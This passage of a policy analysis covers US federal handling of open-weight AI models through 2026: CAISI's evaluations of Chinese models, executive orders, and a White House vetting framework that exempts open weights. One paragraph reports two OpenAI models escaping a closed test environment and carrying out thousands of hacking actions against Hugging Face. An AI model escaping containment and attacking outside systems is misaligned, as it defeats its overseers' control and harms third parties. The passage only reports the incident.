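CAISI also has no published thresholds for triggering a response and no stated power to restrict a model. Its current mandate, published under the body's latest name in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)*, is to evaluate "demonstrable risks", help write voluntary standards and guard against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. If it found that an American company's unreleased model was dangerous, it could warn the company and other agencies,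 but the mandate gives it no power to stop the company from publishing the weights. Officials may have private thresholds, or other agencies might step in, but the plan does not set out such a procedure.

The monitoring may also have become less open. By November 2026 the centre had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A month earlier, The Information had reported that the administration was planning to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026). Officials can monitor risks without publishing their findings, but outsiders then cannot tell whether a model has come close to a danger level.

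Under the plan, CAISI does much of the evidence-gathering and some of the evaluation that NTIA wanted. The plan leaves out NTIA's last step, in which the government could restrict open weights in response to evidence of serious risk.

### Is the NTIA report anywhere in the plan?

The White House did not mention NTIA's 2024 report in the plan. It named the agency twice, once for the meetings on small businesses and once for a separate task on robot and drone manufacturing.

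This does not prove that Trump's advisers ignored the report. Most of the plan's thirty footnotes cite laws and presidential orders, so citing an agency's policy study would have been unusual. They did cite two Biden-era documents, but only to disown or revise them. They said Executive Order 14110 had "foreshadowed an onerous regulatory regime", and they wanted to remove references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from NIST's guidance on managing AI risks. An administration so critical of Biden's AI policy had little reason to credit a Biden-era report, even if it had found the report useful.

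Arguments about start-ups, research and sensitive data could also easily have reached the White House through public comments. More than 10,000 people and organisations had answered the government's request for comments on the plan, and CSET listed the promotion of open models among the respondents' recommendations that "made the cut".

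## What the government did about open-weight models after the plan

The Department of Energy has given open-weight models the most direct federal support since the Action Plan, although the plan's page on them assigned it no role. On 7 August 2026, the department launched the Genesis Open Models Initiative, under which it will produce open-weight models for scientific research and publish them for laboratories, universities and companies to adapt (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). This goes further than anything in the plan, which asked agencies to help others build and use such models.

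The U.S. Department of Energy is developing the first model, Genesis-Science-1, with Arcee, an American company that specialises in open-weight models. The department asked outside organisations for scientific text, code, data and tests, and promised contributors early access for evaluation and credit in the technical report (U.S. Department of Energy, 2026). The first deadline was only a week after the launch, and further rounds are expected every three months. Neither announcement gives a budget. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) treats the initiative as something to build on and argues that the government should also commit tens of billions of dollars to paying American developers who deliver safe and capable open models.

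### What became of the five actions

Only one of the plan's five actions was specifically about open models. It called for NTIA to hold meetings on their adoption by smaller businesses. No public record of such meetings is easy to find, but NTIA may have held small ones without announcing them, so this is only weak evidence that the agency did nothing.

The plan also called for the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) to lead a new national strategy for AI research and development. On 20 August 2026, Stan (2026) wrote in *The US critical tech list has crypto, not open-weight AI* that OSTP still had to produce an AI plan. If Stan meant the research strategy, OSTP had not produced it thirteen months after the Action Plan.

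The other three actions concerned a market for computing power and the NAIRR. Neither is specific to open models, so progress on these actions would reveal little about the government's policy on open models.

Wilkinson (2026), in *Tech sector pours $2.4B in AI tools, compute credits for Genesis Mission*, reported in October that companies including Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were contributing $2.4 billion in AI tools and computing credits to a research consortium. The plan had proposed that companies share such resources with researchers through the NAIRR, but this consortium belongs to the Energy Department's Genesis Mission, which Trump launched by executive order in November 2025. The donation was therefore not a result of the plan, and because it came from the companies, it was not federal spending on open models.

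### CAISI's tests of Chinese models

CAISI published an evaluation of DeepSeek's models in September 2025 and evaluations of two more Chinese open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and Moonshot's Kimi K3, in July 2026. It tested Kimi K3 jointly with the UK's AI Security Institute. The two agencies found that the model's cyber capabilities were significantly weaker than those of other frontier models, according to Axios' *White House draws new AI line on China* (2026).

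CAISI downloaded GLM-5.2's weights and ran the model on its own servers. One test, ExploitBench, measures how far a model gets in turning a known flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine into a working attack. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) gives GLM-5.2 a score of 21.4%, compared with 40.7% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 57.2% for Anthropic's Mythos Preview. The gap was smaller on a set of school-level mathematics problems, where GLM-5.2 scored 98.6% and Mythos Preview 99.5%.

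The model refused most openly malicious hacking requests, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved building an attack without a stated malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did. CAISI noted that people who run the model themselves can bypass its safeguards.

NTIA had wanted the government to monitor these sorts of risk. The Action Plan (reproduced in AGORA's *2025 AI Action Plan*, 2025) also asked CAISI to examine whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points and censor answers. The GLM-5.2 report does not cover either behavior.

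CAISI published its findings on GLM-5.2 about three weeks after the model's release, and its findings on Kimi K3 one week after that model's release. Nobody could have used the GLM-5.2 findings to prevent the release of the weights, because CAISI had obtained the weights from the same public website as everyone else.

### Limits on using Chinese models

Officials considered several ways of keeping Chinese models out of American companies during 2025, according to Axios' *The secret Trump administration battle to fight Chinese AI* (2026):

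- The Commerce Department considered putting Chinese AI developers on its Entity List, which would in effect have cut off American access without a licence.
- The department also drafted rules against Chinese open models under its powers to protect supply chains.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) and the National Cyber Director's office considered a public warning about Chinese AI developers.
- The White House considered an order allowing American companies to host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for breaches.

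Officials who worried about stifling innovation blocked all four. The release of Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 revived the idea, because the model was cheap and came close to the best American ones. DW reported that Trump had threatened to block access to Chinese models. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent accused Chinese companies of copying American models through distillation, in which a developer trains one model on another's outputs. He said sanctions were "on the table". Schwartz of The Information reported that the Commerce Department was also investigating whether companies such as Moonshot had gained access to advanced American chips.

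Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (early August 2026) called the policy on Chinese open models "far from resolved". One of Axios' sources described a slower way to restrict the models than a general ban, involving procurement rules, threats of Entity List designations and public pressure on companies that use them.

The administration separated this dispute from openness itself. Michael Kratsios, one of the Action Plan's signatories, defended ordinary distillation as part of "this open innovation ecosystem" while condemning covert copying on an industrial scale. A contributor to the Council on Foreign Relations' website wrote that "nobody in Washington is currently pushing to ban open-weight models". But one of Axios' sources claimed that leading AI companies or their allies approached the administration every few months with an idea for banning open-source models. OpenAI's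 co-founder Greg Brockman said he had not discussed a ban on Chinese open models with the administration.

In 2026 officials worried mainly about Americans using Chinese open models, whereas NTIA had worried in its 2024 report that rival states would use American ones. A ban on Chinese models would leave American developers free to publish weights, but it would hurt American companies that build on Chinese models.

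### The June 2026 order

On 2 June 2026, Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (White House, 2026), which set up a review of advanced models. He gave several departments 60 days to develop a classified way of measuring models' cyber capabilities and a threshold above which a model would count as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models qualify.

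The order also called for a voluntary framework that would let developers give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners. The government would help choose those partners, so that operators of critical infrastructure could strengthen their defences early. Biden's order, by contrast, had required companies to report on their largest models.

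Trump's order does not distinguish open models from closed ones. But under one of its clauses, the section on frontier models does not authorise any mandatory licence or approval for the "development, publication, release, or distribution" of new models, so officials cannot use that section to require a licence for publishing weights.

Ten days later, the government imposed a binding restriction on closed models. *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* (Khawam, 2026) describes how the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to export Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5 to any foreign person, even one inside the United States. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched off both models for all its customers.

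This resembles what Biden's officials did in January 2025, when they placed export controls on closed models but exempted published weights. The resemblance may come more from export law, which already exempted published technology, than from a shared policy. Still, both administrations put binding controls on access to powerful closed models but did not apply them to open ones.

### The framework shown to companies

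On 4 August the White House showed the finished framework to AI companies. Fortune (2026) listed OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and Nvidia among those present. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers only closed models that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks, and neither criterion is clearly defined. The article also reported an explicit statement that nothing in the framework should be read as restricting open models after their release.

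Three people familiar with the policy described the exemption to POLITICO (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Xinhua, China's state news agency, summarised American reports in more detail in *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), writing that developers would submit closed American models with leading cyber capabilities for vetting and that American open-weight models would be exempt.

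The exemption is well attested, but its exact wording is uncertain. The White House kept the document secret and did not let people at the meeting photograph it, so companies were largely relying on memory, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026) on incident reporting. The document was still unpublished in mid-October, when Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026) listed which models it covers as an unanswered question. Conner called the review a "de facto" licensing system, which suggests he doubted it was as voluntary as the White House maintained.

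### Could open models face review later?

The exemption may not last. Mitchell (2026), in *SCOOP*, an article for the conservative Daily Signal, reported that officials at the meeting said they were considering extending the framework to open-weight models. Xinhua, drawing on The Wall Street Journal, reported that exempt open models might have to undergo review if their capabilities jumped. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources, and only Xinhua's mentions capabilities as the reason.

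If they are right, the administration's position has moved closer to NTIA's. NTIA also wanted to leave existing open models alone and reconsider if the evidence changed. But NTIA kept open the option of restricting publication, while Trump's officials were discussing a voluntary review. The June order also requires the cyber benchmark to be classified, whereas NTIA did not intend to keep its thresholds secret by default.

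The trigger also has the weakness NTIA had acknowledged in its own method. If officials learn of a jump in capability by testing a published model, they can review only the next one.

### The case for the exemption and the objections

Supporters of the exemption could point out that open models were less capable than the leading closed ones. An incident in July had also just given officials a reason to act on closed models. Two OpenAI models escaped a closed testing environment and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts many open models. They carried out 17,600 hacking actions there in five days, according to Hugging Face's analysis.

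A voluntary scheme also depends on developers wanting good relations with the American government. "China doesn't care about that," a source told Axios. If the scheme covered American open models, their developers might face delays that Chinese competitors would avoid.

Others worried about competition. David Sacks, by then an outside adviser, accused the leading closed-model companies of wanting the government "to eliminate their open-source competition". An August industry letter published by Microsoft (2026) argued that open weights let start-ups, universities and public bodies use advanced AI without training a model from scratch or paying frontier prices. Jensen Huang, chief executive of Nvidia, a leading American developer of open-weight models, met Trump, Bessent and the Commerce Secretary the week before the framework meeting, though this does not prove that he obtained the exemption.

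Suresh Venkatasubramanian, who advised Biden's White House on AI, warned in comments to Axios that the government's approach could help Chinese open-source developers. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a think tank, thought the administration was more afraid of a few closed-model companies dominating the market than of Chinese competition.

Just Security's *Regulate, Don't Ban, Chinese AI Models* proposed testing every model, open or closed, for risks including cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and making access to the American market depend on the results. This would close the gap between American and foreign developers, but enforcement would be difficult. Another Just Security article noted that nobody can recall weights such as Kimi K3's once people have downloaded them.

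That irreversibility is also a reason to test open models before closed ones. Ten days after the White House meeting, Z.ai said it would hold back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because the model was so good at finding and exploiting security flaws, as Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported. So a developer can test a model before publishing its weights and still release it openly, although two weeks is a short time to fix a serious problem.

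### The list of critical technologies

OSTP's August 2026 strategy for national security science and technology also left out open-weight AI. It lists AI and autonomy, with 12 subfields, as one of 15 critical areas of technology, but Stan found no mention of open weights or open-source software in its 24 pages.

The omission suggests that OSTP did not treat open models as a priority in this document, even though the Action Plan had said they had "geostrategic value". But it is weak evidence that the administration had withdrawn its support, because OSTP stated that its lists were not comprehensive, and openness is a way of releasing a model rather than a branch of AI research like robotics or planning. The Energy Department had also launched its open-model programme that same month.

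### How much time policymakers have

In July 2026, estimates from two official bodies indicated that open models took well under a year to match leading closed ones, a lag that NTIA called the "policymaking runway". The UK's AI Security Institute put leading open models four to seven months behind on cyber capabilities, as Hedlin recounted. CAISI's comparisons for GLM-5.2 imply a lag of about four months on cyber and six overall.

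The two bodies measured slightly different things, since the UK institute's range is for leading open models as a group and CAISI's figures are for a single model. The choice of tests can also change the result. CAISI included some unpublished tests, which developers cannot easily prepare for. Z.ai placed GLM-5.2's coding ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and 4.8's, but CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on an unpublished software test.

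The gap can shrink suddenly when someone publishes a strong open model, then grow again when a closed-model company releases a better one. CAISI's comparisons use the release dates of the matching closed models, so officials who see such models before release have more time than the measured gap. Under the August framework, they might gain up to an extra month.

These gaps leave little time for a policy of waiting for evidence. After Biden's order, NTIA took nine months to study open weights and publish its recommendations. If officials began a study that long when a dangerous capability first appeared in a closed model, an open model would probably have the capability before they finished. In 2026, the Trump administration took only about two months to get from the June order to the framework, but that was for a voluntary scheme. A binding rule would probably take longer, especially if it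 needed a new law.

Another difficulty is that most capable open-weight models are Chinese, as Hedlin pointed out. CAISI judged that GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model from any country when it came out. If Chinese developers stay ahead, they will probably release weights with a dangerous capability before any American developer can. Restricting American weights would then do little to reduce the danger. By NTIA's standard of marginal risk, this strengthens the case for exempting American open models, at least until they catch up.

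The time may be more useful for preparing defences. In the June order, Trump also told the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and infrastructure operators could find software flaws and distribute fixes. The clearinghouse fits NTIA's advice that the government could sometimes reduce the danger elsewhere without restricting a model, and it would help defend against Chinese models as well as American ones.

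Congress could still choose a different course. Dille reported on 2 December that the Business Software Alliance was asking lawmakers to protect access to open-weight models, citing lower costs across the economy (*Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models*, 2026).
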